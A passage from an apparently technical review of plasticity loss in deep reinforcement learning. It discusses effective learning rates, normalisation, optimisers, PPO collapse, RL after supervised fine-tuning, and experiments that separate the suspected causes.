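Only the direction of the weight vector affects the output. If the weights grow by a factor $c$, the gradient becomes $c$ times smaller, and a step of a given length turns the weight vector $c$ times less. Under gradient descent both effects apply, so the effective learning rate falls by a factor of $c^2$. Adam rescales the gradient, which largely removes the first effect, so the effective learning rate falls by a factor of about $c$. When the weights have grown fivefold, a step changes the network 25 times less under gradient descent and about five times less under Adam.

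The output doesn't change along the direction of $\theta$, so the gradient is always perpendicular to $\theta$. A plain gradient step therefore always makes the weight vector longer.

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, demonstrated the effect by training a small convolutional network to memorise random labels for CIFAR-10 images, replacing the labels 500 times. Without normalisation, the weights grew, the output became extremely sensitive to them, and performance fell. With layer normalisation, the weights also grew and performance on later tasks also fell, this time because the output had become insensitive to the weights. The researchers then shrank the normalised network's weights back to their initial norm after every task, and it kept learning as well as a fresh network for hundreds of tasks. Rescaling the weights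 did not change the network's predictions, so the shrinking effective learning rate was clearly a cause of the earlier decline in this experiment.

One benefit of layer normalisation also depends on the optimiser. If it comes before the ReLU, each unit's normalised input depends on all the others in the layer, so even a dead unit gets a small gradient. This gradient would hardly matter under gradient descent, but Adam rescales it into a step of ordinary size, which gives the unit a chance to recover.

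Their method, Normalize-and-Project, puts layer normalisation before every activation function and regularly rescales each layer's weights to their initial norm. An explicit schedule then controls the learning rate. On a shorter version of the random-label task, with 200 sets of labels, they compared several remedies for plasticity loss, including penalties on the weights and shrink and perturb. The remedies' results differed widely in ordinary networks. When combined with Normalize-and-Project, nearly all improved and the gaps between them narrowed, and in a fully connected network their learning curves almost coincided. These remedies may therefore work largely by controlling the scale of weights and activations.

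### Why a constant effective learning rate can hurt an agent

As a network's weights grow, its effective learning rate slowly decays. This decay helped Rainbow, even though an RL agent's targets never stop changing. When Lyle and colleagues held the effective learning rate constant, the agent often scored lower than one whose weights could grow, and in some games it made no progress at all.

A linear schedule that lowered the learning rate from $6.25\times10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$ closed this gap. Over 57 Atari games with four seeds, Normalize-and-Project with the schedule beat plain Rainbow, Rainbow with layer normalisation, and Normalize-and-Project with a constant rate. In several games the score rose sharply near the end of the decay, and changing the schedule's end point often moved the rise earlier or later. The agents apparently had to reach a particular learning rate before they could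 learn some part of the game. This may also explain why weight penalties harm Atari agents, since a penalty that keeps the weights small also keeps the effective learning rate from falling.

The same decay becomes a problem when the task changes. Lyle and colleagues trained agents on ten Atari games in sequence, for 20 million frames each, and then repeated the cycle. They reset the optimiser and restarted the learning-rate schedule at every switch, which assumes that the agent knows when the game changes. In the second cycle, the agent with Normalize-and-Project learned about as well as a freshly initialised network. Rainbow did poorly with and without layer normalisation even though its optimiser was also reset, so stale optimiser state cannot have been its main problem.

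### Raising the effective learning rate again

A learning rate schedule that decays only once leaves an agent taking small steps for the rest of training. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* tests what happens when the effective learning rate goes back up. One experiment trains a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 117, using a fifth of all possible pairs. The network memorises these pairs within about 1,000 steps but may take much longer to get new pairs right. When the size of the weights was held fixed, a large enough learning rate made the network generalise quickly and consistently. When the weights could grow, the network needed a strong weight penalty to do the same.

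Raising the rate can work even late in training. After several hundred thousand steps at a rate too low for generalisation, raising it to 0.01 and then lowering it again produced perfect accuracy on new pairs, while raising it to 0.001 did not. But a large rate was not always enough. When layer normalisation made the inputs to the attention layer too large, the network with fixed weights failed to generalise until a further penalty reduced those inputs.

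In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, networks trained first on 10%, 50% or 100% of the images and then on all of them. Networks with fixed weight norms and a second rise in the learning rate reached the same test accuracy regardless of how much data they had started with. When the weights were free to grow, the same rise changed the learned features less, and a gap in accuracy remained. This supports the view that some of the damage from early data persists because later steps are too small to undo it.

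The evidence from RL is more mixed. In Rainbow agents with one update every four environment steps, raising the learning rate repeatedly gave about the same final scores as lowering it once. With one update per step, repeated raising helped DQN more, but training was unstable in games such as Seaquest and Krull. Ten cycles of raising and lowering the rate over the first 40 million frames, followed by a constant low rate, gave large and consistent improvements in both DQN and Rainbow. An agent seems to need large steps to replace old features and then a long period of small steps to make use of the new ones.

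### Better optimisers as a test

If the optimiser explains much of plasticity loss, then a better one should prevent it without any change to the network. Adam has a known weakness here, because it rescales each weight on its own. Suppose that two weights have the Hessian

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.99 \\ 0.99 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A quadratic loss in two weights can have a curvature of 1.99 when the weights move together and 0.01 when they move in opposite directions. Each weight on its own has a curvature of 1, so rescaling each weight's step by its own curvature changes nothing, and learning remains about 200 times slower in the flat direction. A second-order optimiser multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a curvature matrix, so learning is equally fast in both directions. The full matrix is far too large for a neural network, so Kronecker-factored methods approximate it with Kronecker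 products of much smaller matrices.

Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used such an optimiser, Kron, with PQN on Atari games. With the default optimiser, a variant of Adam, scores collapsed as they added layers. Gradients shrank, more units went dormant and the effective rank of the features fell. Kron prevented the collapse in the same architecture. The paper also reports an improvement in 90% of 57 games, with a median gain of 83%, but this comes from combining Kron with extra connections that carry the image features directly to every later layer, so it doesn't measure the effect of Kron alone.

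A cleaner comparison used SimBa, an architecture for robot control that already has layer normalisation and residual connections. Creus Castanyer and colleagues replaced its optimiser, AdamW, with Kron and kept every other setting. With AdamW, both SAC and DDPG, an older agent with a deterministic policy, got worse as the networks grew. With Kron, both kept improving. The optimiser therefore accounts for much of the failure of large networks, although Kron needs more computation per update. The result is weaker evidence about networks of the usual size, where the default optimiser worked reasonably well.

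Other work suggests that a better optimiser reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. On CIFAR-10 with changing labels, Saheb Pasand and colleagues found that Kron alone spread features more evenly than Adam or RAdam did, but adding their penalty still improved results with all three. With Adam, the penalty raised average training accuracy over the run from 33% to 50% and cut the share of dormant units from 18.5% to 0.4%.

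*SingularClip* (2026) reports something similar for Muon, an optimiser that makes each update to a weight matrix equally strong in all directions. In theory this should keep the matrix from stretching unevenly, but Muon computes its updates approximately and the errors accumulate. On a long sequence of ImageNet tasks, the matrices still became more uneven, though less so than under Adam. Muon performed better when combined with the paper's own remedy, which suggests that the remaining unevenness reduces plasticity. Neither of these two experiments involved RL.

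Goldie, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?*, replaced the update rule with a small recurrent network called OPEN. It receives each weight's gradient and momentum, along with inputs that reflect suspected causes of training difficulties: how far the agent is through its current batch and through training, the depth of the weight's layer, and how dormant the unit that the weight feeds is. An evolutionary search adjusted OPEN to maximise the final return of PPO agents, with no separate reward for keeping units active.

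OPEN matched or beat Adam and other optimisers on the environments it had trained on, and transferred better than Adam to some new ones, including Craftax-Classic. Goldie and colleagues ran the search with only one random seed because it took on the order of a month on a single GPU. The result shows that Adam can be improved on in RL. However, OPEN also adds learned noise to the policy's weights, which can revive dormant units but also makes the agent explore more, so higher returns are not by themselves evidence of better plasticity.

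## Plasticity loss in agents that train only on fresh data

Most of the explanations so far involve a replay buffer, a target network or the maximum over the next actions. PPO, an on-policy method, trains only on data from its current policy and usually has none of these, so any plasticity it loses must have other causes.

### What PPO leaves out and what still changes

A PPO agent plays for a fixed number of steps, trains on that batch for a few passes and then discards it. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) mostly used batches of 1,024 steps and three passes, so their agent trained on each transition three times. A SAC agent with the usual settings trains on each transition about 256 times.

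PPO's critic estimates the value of a state under the current policy. Its targets depend partly on its own predictions, but less than DQN's do. With Juliani and Ash's settings, a target includes about 20 real rewards on average before using the critic's estimate for the rest of the return. The targets also use the actions the policy took, so they don't involve a maximum over estimated action values, which would favour estimates that happen to be too high.

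PPO then works out each action's advantage $\hat A$, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic expected. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the batch and $\pi_\theta$ the one in training, PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)\Big], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)} .$$

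Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and the old policy chose a good action with probability 0.5. Raising this probability to 0.6 increases the objective, but beyond 0.6 the objective is flat and the sample's gradient is zero. Clipping is meant to keep the new policy within a trust region around the old one, because data from the old policy is a poor guide to policies that behave very differently.

PPO's data, targets and reference policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ still change as the policy improves, and Adam's statistics usually carry over between batches. Experiments with PPO therefore cannot rule out changing data, bootstrapping, growing weights or the optimiser as causes of plasticity loss.

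### New mazes and scrambled views

Juliani and Ash trained PPO agents in ten rounds and changed the environment between rounds. In their main task, the agent has 100 steps to collect blue jewels in a small maze, worth a point each, and avoid red ones, which cost a point. Each round starts with 100 mazes with random walls and jewels. The researchers tested three kinds of change:

- **Permute:** they scrambled the agent's view of the maze in a new way each round.
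- **Window:** they replaced the 100 mazes with 100 new ones.
- **Expand:** they added 100 new mazes to the existing ones.

One study compared an agent that kept its weights with one that started every round from new weights. The agent that kept its weights fell clearly behind in the permute and window conditions. In the expand condition, its earlier training helped somewhat on the training mazes, but it did worse on unseen mazes. The new mazes came from the same random generator as the old ones, so agents can lose plasticity even when the kind of data stays the same.

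Some remedies that had helped agents with replay buffers failed here. CReLU helped in the window and expand conditions but not with scrambled views. Resetting the output layers failed in all three conditions, and plasticity injection did worse than no remedy. Juliani and Ash suspect that these methods depend on independent samples from a fixed distribution, which on-policy data does not provide.

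Plasticity injection may have failed simply because Juliani and Ash applied it only to the output layers, which are linear. Adding a new linear layer and subtracting its frozen copy still gives one linear layer with the same predictions, and its trainable weights receive the same gradient as before, so the treatment has little plasticity to restore. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues had replaced the last two layers, which have an activation function between them. New output layers also cannot supply the new early features that a scrambled view requires.

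The remedies that worked best, which Juliani and Ash call "regenerative", pull the weights back towards their initial distribution. They include a penalty on large weights, a penalty on the distance from the initial weights, and shrink and perturb. ReDo is also regenerative, but it was the weakest of the group and did worse than no remedy in the expand condition.

The most successful method was a soft version of shrink and perturb, which changes every weight slightly after each update:

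$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\theta + \beta\,\theta_{\text{new}} .$$

Here $\theta_{\text{new}}$ is a fresh draw from the initial distribution and $\beta = 10^{-6}$. Over 100,000 updates, the method shrinks a weight that gets no gradient by about 10%. The random draws mostly cancel, and the spread they add is less than a thousandth of the spread at initialisation. At this setting, the method is almost purely slow weight decay, so its success is not evidence that networks need injected noise.

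Layer normalisation restored learning on the training mazes but had inconsistent effects on new ones. With scrambled views, agents using it did worse on new mazes than agents with no remedy. Combining it with soft shrink and perturb solved both problems and gave the best results overall.

The results were similar in CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. Juliani and Ash also tried two regenerative methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the agent sees new rooms only as it explores. Both methods raised the agent's reward over 20 runs. But Juliani and Ash set $\beta$ to $10^{-8}$ for this game. At that value, a million updates shrink the weights by only 1%, so it is hard to see how soft shrink and perturb produced its gain.

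Across remedies and conditions, agents with larger weights and more dead units lost more reward after the first round. When Juliani and Ash put all their measurements into one regression, weight size still predicted training reward, but the number of dead units did not. Only the number of dead units predicted reward on new mazes. These correlations partly reflect which remedies worked, because most of the successful ones limit the weights directly. Weight growth is a plausible cause, but in the 128 DQN agents of Lyle and colleagues, its correlation with plasticity was positive on some tasks and negative on others.

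### Collapsing features and the trust region

In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) studied PPO on six Atari games and four simulated-robot tasks, none of which changed during training. They varied the number of passes through each batch, PPO's closest equivalent to a replay ratio.

The inputs to the last hidden layer's activation functions grew in every game and task. The effective rank of the policy's features fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot settings (four tasks, each with two activation functions). Extra passes sped up both changes, and in three games and three robot tasks the policy's performance collapsed. The researchers also trained copies of the networks to imitate a randomly initialised one. Both the critic and the policy became worse at imitating it during training, and the policy's imitation error rose sharply around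 the collapse.

In a collapsed policy, every unit in the last hidden layer was dead. Only the output layer's bias had any effect, so the agent chose almost at random in every state. This is the opposite of the familiar failure in which a policy puts too much probability on one action and stops exploring. In Phoenix, the critic's features still had a high rank when the policy collapsed, so they were not the source of the problem.

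Clipping should prevent such drastic changes, but it limits each sample separately, while an update on one state also changes the policy in others. Suppose that only one unit is still active, with an output of 1 in state $x$ and 3 in state $y$. The agent has two actions, each with probability 0.5, and the same action is good in both states. With a limit of 1.2 on the ratio $\rho$, clipping should keep the probability of that action from rising above 0.6. The probability reaches 0.6 in $y$ when it is still only 0.53 in $x$. Samples from $x$ then keep raising it in both states, and by the time it reaches 0.6 in $x$, it is 0.77 in $y$, where $\rho$ is 1.54.

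With many active units, the features of different states overlap less, so this spillover is smaller. The measurements are consistent with this account. Around the collapse, the ratios went far outside the clipping limits, but while the features were still rich, the ratios had no clear relation to how rich they were. The mechanism therefore explains why clipping can't stop a collapse that is already close, but not why the features begin to deteriorate.

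Moalla and colleagues then added a penalty on changes in the inputs to the policy's activation functions since the agent collected the batch. In the games Phoenix and NameThisGame, this raised the rank, reduced violations of the clipping limits and prevented the collapse. The penalty also keeps the policy closer to the one that collected the batch, so the result doesn't prove that better features prevented the collapse. Resetting Adam's averages after each batch, or giving them equal decay rates, improved the features on Atari but did not prevent collapse.

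Sharing layers between the policy and the critic helped in games with frequent rewards but hurt performance in Gravitar, where rewards are rare. Hiding 90% of the rewards in Phoenix made sharing harmful there too. A critic with few rewards to predict learns poor features, which the policy also uses when the two share layers.

### Long runs with a simulated ant

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained PPO to make a simulated ant walk forwards and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. Over 100 runs, the standard agent did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. Giving Adam's two averages the same decay rate, which prevents the oversized steps that follow a jump in the gradient, reduced the decline but did not stop it. Agents with a penalty on large weights largely kept their ability to adapt.

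The agent also failed when the friction never changed. Its average performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had gone dormant, the rank of its features had dropped and its weights had grown steadily. A weight penalty reduced the decline but made the weights so small that the agent could not commit to good behaviour.

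Continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues propose, did better. It rates each hidden unit by the average size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights, and regularly reinitialises the lowest-rated units in the same way as ReDo. It does this very slowly, at about one unit every 200 updates for a layer of 512 units in one of their image experiments. They conclude that networks need a random component in addition to gradient descent to keep learning. Their results with the ant are weaker evidence for this, because a weight penalty alone was enough when the friction changed, and they always combined continual backpropagation with a light weight penalty.

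*Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the same decline in several other simulated-robot tasks. With Adam, the difference between each new policy and the one before it grew during training. When the researchers kept every weight within a fixed range, these differences stayed small and the agents kept improving.

Grieco and colleagues reran the ant experiment with changing friction, again with 100 seeds, and recorded $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the exploration noise. In the standard agent, $\sigma$ collapsed along with the reward. The weight penalty, with or without continual backpropagation, kept $\sigma$ much higher. They then forced a standard agent to follow the $\sigma$ schedule of an agent with tuned Adam and a weight penalty, and it earned comparable rewards without the penalty.

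That is strong evidence that shrinking exploration noise causes much of the decline on this benchmark. The ranking of the remedies also changed when the final policies acted without noise, with continual backpropagation scoring about 20% below the weight penalty alone. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to $\sigma^2$ prevented the collapse, but rewards levelled off slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods. The agent needed safe step sizes and enough noise to discover new ways of walking.

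The explanation does not cover every PPO agent. Atari agents choose among discrete actions, so their policies have no $\sigma$, and the policies that collapsed in Moalla and colleagues' experiments became more random, not less.

A PPO agent can also stop improving without losing plasticity. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, attribute some plateaus to noisy batches. If the policy moves too far on each noisy estimate, it circles around a good solution without reaching it. Agents with standard settings plateaued in under ten billion steps, but those trained with more than a million parallel environments kept improving for up to a trillion. According to *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026), larger batches of independently collected experience often help PPO. A plateau is therefore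 weak evidence of plasticity loss unless researchers also test the network's ability to learn.

### Which causes are unnecessary

Juliani and Ash compared PPO agents with fresh networks, and Moalla and colleagues directly measured how well PPO agents could fit new targets. Both studies found plasticity loss. These agents had no long-lived replay buffer and no maximum in their targets, so plasticity loss can occur without long-term replay or overestimation from maximisation.

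Plasticity loss in PPO does not show that replay buffers and heavy data reuse are harmless in agents that have them. In Li and colleagues' experiments with recorded data, extra updates alone made SAC agents worse, and in Hussing and colleagues' priming experiment, the critic's values diverged during heavy training on a small buffer. PPO also reuses its data on a small scale, and Moalla and colleagues' policies collapsed sooner with more passes through each batch. Experiments with PPO also can't establish whether bootstrapping is necessary for plasticity loss, because PPO's critic still trains partly on its own predictions.

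### Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning

After pretraining a language model, developers often fine-tune it to imitate example answers and then train it further with RL. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the imitation stage goes on for too long. They fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, a small language model, on mathematics problems for either 2 or 32 passes through the data. They then trained both versions with GRPO, an on-policy method that samples several answers to each problem and scores each one relative to the others. GRPO has no critic, so it has no bootstrapped targets and no value estimates that could diverge.

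Before RL began, the models trained with 2 and 32 passes had similar scores, but the 32-pass model had moved much further from its pretrained weights, with a few very large changes. Its next-token predictions also had much lower entropy, 0.024 compared with 0.184 (entropy is zero when all the probability is on one token). During RL, the 32-pass model had much larger gradients than the 2-pass model, but its weights changed less.

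The table gives average scores, with mathematics and other subjects weighted equally.

| Starting point for RL | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 passes of fine-tuning | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes, then repaired | 5.4 | 17.5 |

The repair first averages the overtrained weights with those of the pretrained model, then restores the pretrained weights of the small share of units that contribute most to the overconfident predictions. Averaging alone reached 17.0 after RL. This resembles shrink and perturb, but it pulls the weights towards a pretrained network rather than a random one, so it keeps what the model learned in pretraining.

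Liu and colleagues define plasticity as the ability to improve through RL, which is broader than the ability to fit new targets. An overconfident model may fail to improve because it explores too little. If all eight sampled answers to a problem are nearly identical, they earn the same reward, and GRPO gets no learning signal from comparing them. The shrinking $\sigma$ in the ant experiments is a similar problem. The large gradients suggest that lack of exploration is not the only cause, but a supervised test on new targets would better distinguish it from a reduced ability to fit them.

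The effect was also smaller in a larger model, Qwen3-8B, trained on simulated customer service. After RL, the overtrained version scored lower than the moderately trained one on retail tasks (70.3 compared with 78.3) but higher on airline tasks (19.9 compared with 16.1).

### Plasticity loss and model size

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested whether larger language models avoid plasticity loss in supervised training, without RL. They trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding word embeddings, and cycled repeatedly through eight languages with 5 billion tokens of text per language. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly its error fell.

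At first, the earlier languages helped larger models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model became slower at learning it, but the decline began later in larger models. The 5-million-parameter model got worse right after the first cycle, while one with 83 million parameters did so only after the seventh. The researchers reset the optimiser before every language, so stale statistics cannot explain the decline. They estimate that it starts after

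$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\, P^{0.83}$$

language blocks of 5 billion tokens, where $P$ is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion parameters, the formula (with the unrounded exponent of 0.8269) predicts a start after about 1.8 trillion tokens. This agrees roughly with an earlier study, which found that billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining.

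Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on a fixed mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt changes in the data are not necessary for plasticity loss either, at least in supervised networks. The loss was slower on the mixture. The 27-million-parameter model took 475 billion tokens to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at the first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated.

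The symptoms of plasticity loss seen in small control networks only partly carried over to these larger models. Weights tended to grow, and in the 53-million-parameter model more than 95% of the units in one layer went dormant. But in a model twice that size, the average weight shrank for 12 cycles while learning kept getting worse. The 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity of the three models examined closely, yet its share of dormant units did not grow after the fifth cycle.

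The effect was also milder in these language models, which learned a new language slightly more slowly, whereas PPO agents in the ant task stopped walking altogether. One reason may be that the language models had normalisation layers and weight decay, which Moalla and colleagues' agents lacked. Neither language-model study followed a model through a very long run of RL, so it is still unclear whether one could collapse as the ant's policy did. The formula is also uncertain for the largest current models. It predicts that plasticity loss starts after about 80 trillion tokens in a model with 100 billion parameters, but such a model is over 300 times the size of the largest one in the experiment.

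## How the causes interact and how experiments separate them

The suspected causes of plasticity loss usually act together. When an agent's policy improves, it sees new states, its values and targets grow, and Adam's statistics go out of date, often within the same few thousand updates. Researchers have often inferred the cause from a remedy's success, but the most effective remedies change several of these things at once.

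### Why a successful remedy seldom identifies a cause

Layer normalisation keeps the inputs to the activation functions in a stable range, so fewer units die or become linear. It also limits the size of a layer's output, which makes extreme value estimates less likely. It lets some gradient reach dead units, and it makes the effective learning rate fall as the weights grow. Any of these effects could explain why an agent learns better with layer normalisation, and Klein and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say which one matters most.

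In 2024, Lyle and colleagues tested the parts of normalisation separately on image classifiers with changing labels. Most of the gain came from dividing the inputs by their standard deviation, not from subtracting their mean. They then shifted the input of every ReLU up or down by 1 after normalisation. If a layer's normalised inputs follow a bell curve, this shift leaves about 84% or 16% of the units active instead of half. Many of these networks still did better than networks without normalisation, so keeping the inputs in a stable range seems to matter more than exactly where that range lies. Because the networks were classifiers, the experiments can't show how much an agent gains from the limit on its value estimates.

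A reset is an even less specific test because it changes several possible causes at once. Bordne and Biedenkapp, for example, reinitialise the policy, the critics and Adam's statistics every 200,000 steps, which removes dead units, large weights, overfitted features and inflated values together. Klein and colleagues add that a new critic overestimates different actions, so the agent also explores differently. A gain after a reset therefore doesn't prove that the old network had trouble learning.

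Published agents combine remedies, which makes the causes harder to separate. Klein and colleagues compare six such combinations. Four include layer normalisation, three full resets and two a penalty on large weights.

Some experiments are more informative because they include a control with a remedy's side effects but not its supposed benefit. In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) added artificial experience to an agent's training batches, using actions the current policy would take in one version and random actions in another. Only the first version helped, so extra data alone could not explain the gain.

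Researchers can also create a suspected fault in a healthy network. To test linear units, Lyle and colleagues replaced every weight in a small, newly initialised network with its absolute value. The inputs were handwritten digits, whose pixel values are never negative, so every unit in the second layer received only positive sums and acted as a linear function. The network made no progress in 2,000 steps, although it did learn when the weights kept their original signs. But a purely linear classifier can learn handwritten digits fairly well, so linear units alone probably don't explain the complete failure. Positive weights also make all units respond in much the same way to every image, which may have done more harm.

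The table lists a direct test of each suspected cause.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result | What it left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing targets | Lyle and colleagues kept the images and drew new random labels | Plasticity fell, and fell faster when more labels changed at once | How many of an agent's target changes require new features |
| Changing data | Igl and colleagues added correctly labelled images after every pass | Networks fitted the training data but did worse on new images | Whether new states also make new targets harder to fit |
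| Overfitting to early data | Li and colleagues fed one agent's recorded data to new agents and varied only the number of updates | More updates gave lower returns | Whether memorisation or bootstrapping did the harm |
| Large average targets | Lyle and colleagues added a constant to targets that never changed | A larger constant made later targets harder to fit | How much this matters for agents with clipped or rescaled rewards |
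| Wrong values for untried actions | Voelcker and colleagues compared artificial data with the policy's actions and with random ones | Only the policy's actions stabilised learning | Whether agents in other environments have the same problem |
| Stale optimiser statistics | Lyle and colleagues reset Adam when the labels changed and kept the weights | About half as many units died | Why the other half still died |
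| Shrinking effective learning rate | Lyle and colleagues, in another 2024 paper, rescaled a normalised network's weights without changing its predictions | The network kept learning for hundreds of tasks | Why Atari agents do better when the rate falls |
| Shrinking exploration noise | Grieco and colleagues made a PPO agent follow another agent's noise schedule | It earned comparable rewards without a weight penalty | Why agents with discrete actions also collapse |

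Most of these tests used image classifiers or a single type of agent. They can show that a cause does harm on its own, but not how much of an ordinary agent's plasticity loss it accounts for.

### Repairing one mechanism at a time

In the same 2024 paper, Lyle and colleagues asked whether the mechanisms are independent. They call two mechanisms independent if there is a learning problem in which completely removing one still leaves plasticity loss from the other. This is a weak requirement, because one such problem is enough and the two mechanisms may still influence each other.

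Several experiments show that fixing one cause of plasticity loss can leave others in place. In long runs with random labels, a convolutional network with layer normalisation but no penalty on large weights eventually lost plasticity, while a network with both did not. Another experiment used photographs from wildlife cameras, training a network for 2,000 steps at one location before moving to another. A network with only the weight penalty got worse over time, but one that also had layer normalisation did not. Targets with a large average value harmed later learning even in networks with layer normalisation, so keeping the inputs to the activation functions stable does not solve that problem.

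Fixing one mechanism can make another worse. Dead units pass no gradient, which stops the weights below them from growing. Layer normalisation keeps units alive, and weight growth is often most pronounced in networks that have it. Adam's stale statistics also add to the effect of changing labels, because they enlarge the steps that kill units after the change. This is why resetting Adam could reduce the number of dead units but not prevent them all.

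Lyle and colleagues looked for the best remedy for each mechanism separately and then combined the best ones, an approach they compare to stacking slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. This takes far fewer experiments than testing every combination. With five candidate remedies for each of three mechanisms, for example, there are 15 remedies to test separately but 125 combinations.

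For weight growth, rescaling the weights to their initial size slowed learning, and penalising large features worked less well than normalisation. For unstable activations, normalisation improved both plasticity and learning speed. Resetting saturated units preserved plasticity better than ordinary training but sometimes slowed learning on a single task. The experiments also covered three methods that act on the whole network: a penalty on large gradients, a penalty that keeps some features near their initial values, and a second-order optimiser. None consistently beat layer normalisation combined with a weight penalty.

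They also tested this combination on more kinds of change. They trained three types of network on 20 tasks in a row, each with new labels for CIFAR-10 images. The images also changed in some sequences, and new classes arrived over time in others. Accuracy tended to rise over the sequence instead of falling. In a longer test, a fully connected network still reached almost 100% accuracy after 200 sets of random labels and 40 million steps. The combination removed most of the plasticity loss in these synthetic tasks.

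Combining layer normalisation with a weight penalty did not transfer fully to RL. On 57 Atari games, layer normalisation modestly but consistently improved Rainbow and C51, a variant of DQN that predicts a probability for each of 51 possible returns. Both agents already use a classification loss, which protects them against large targets. The weight penalty interfered with learning unless it was very weak. A penalty of $10^{-7}$, a hundred times weaker than the one used for the classifiers, slightly slowed weight growth and did no harm, but it did not help.

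Measurements in the game Seaquest suggest why. The agent's weights grew only modestly and stayed several orders of magnitude below the level at which the classifiers had trouble. The penalty apparently addressed a problem the agent did not have, and it may have done harm by keeping the effective learning rate high. Weight growth can therefore cause plasticity loss in a long series of classification tasks and still matter little in an agent that plays one game.

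### Sixty-four versions of one agent

Nauman and colleagues combined remedies within a single algorithm, SAC. Each version of the agent could include one method from each of three groups:

- Value corrections: clipped double Q-learning, or one of two methods that adjust during training how pessimistic the targets are.
- Constraints on the critic network: layer normalisation, a penalty on large weights, or spectral normalisation, which divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value.
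- Remedies for plasticity loss: full resets, CReLU activations, or the SAM optimiser.

An agent could also use no method from a given group, which gives $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ versions. The researchers trained each version with ten seeds, at both 2 and 16 updates per environment step, on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and seven from Meta-World, in which a robot arm handles objects. Each method appears in 16 versions, so its average effect depends less on one lucky pairing than it would in a test with a single agent.

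Layer and spectral normalisation reduced overestimation more than methods designed to reduce it. Adding a value correction to an agent that already had a network constraint or a plasticity remedy usually lowered its returns. Clipped double Q-learning helped with walking and running but hurt the robot-arm tasks. In most of the robot-arm tasks, the critics underestimated about as often as they overestimated, so always taking the lower of two estimates probably made many estimates less accurate.

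Some methods worked only in combination. The weight penalty did poorly on its own, but together with resets at 16 updates per step it did better than either method alone. Adding one remedy at a time to plain SAC would not have shown this benefit. The best choice also depended on the task. Layer normalisation was essential for the simulated dog but did very poorly on Meta-World, where spectral normalisation was best at the higher replay ratio.

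The researchers also compared full resets with ReDo, which reinitialises only dormant units. Outside the dog tasks, both reduced overestimation, the size of the critic's gradients and the share of dormant units. Full resets still gave higher returns on both benchmarks. Either full resets reduced these symptoms more than ReDo did, or part of their benefit came from something the three measures don't capture.

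Nauman and colleagues pooled all the runs and calculated rank correlations to see which symptoms accompany poor performance. A rank correlation measures how closely the order of the runs on one quantity matches their order on another. The table shows the main results.

| Tasks | Strongest relation with return | Other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | Overestimation, negative | Larger critic gradients and weights also went with lower returns |
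| Control Suite without the dog | Overestimation, negative | Strongly negative for dormant units; the sign for gradient size differs from the other two groups |
| Simulated dog | Size of the critic's gradients, negative | Overestimation was highest here but predicted returns less well |

Overfitting had the least consistent relation with returns, with a positive correlation on some tasks and a negative one on others. Runs with many dormant units usually had lower returns, but they did well on one easy task in which the arm only has to reach a point.

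The researchers measured overestimation as the critic's prediction minus the return the agent obtained, so poor performance raises the measure even when the prediction is the same. If two critics both predict 50 and their agents earn 40 and 10, the measured overestimation is 10 for the better agent and 40 for the worse one. This accounts for part of the correlation between overestimation and poor performance.

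Pooling 64 versions also makes the correlations harder to interpret. If resets raise returns and reduce both overestimation and dormancy, all three will correlate across the runs, even if only overestimation or only dormancy affects learning. Nauman and colleagues suspect that overestimation predicts returns only after an agent has solved more basic problems. The dog tasks fit this idea, because the critic's gradients exploded there even at the lower replay ratio.

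The results may not apply to agents that learn from images. In a small test with three seeds and one update per step, layer normalisation and resets together raised the average score of the image-based agent DrQ from 75 to 167 on a hopping task, but lowered it from 173 to 89 on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum.

### Noise as a test of plasticity loss

Bordne and Biedenkapp tried to separate the causes by making the agent's experience noisier. Random noise with an average of zero should cancel out over training if every sample has the same influence on the final network. If early samples have more influence, their noise could leave a lasting bias, and remedies for plasticity loss should help more as the noise increases.

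One study trained SAC for a million steps on three simulated robots and added noise to either the agent's observations or its actions. At each noise level, it compared plain SAC with versions that had resets, layer normalisation or both. It tried 1, 4 and 8 updates per step and kept the best setting for each method.

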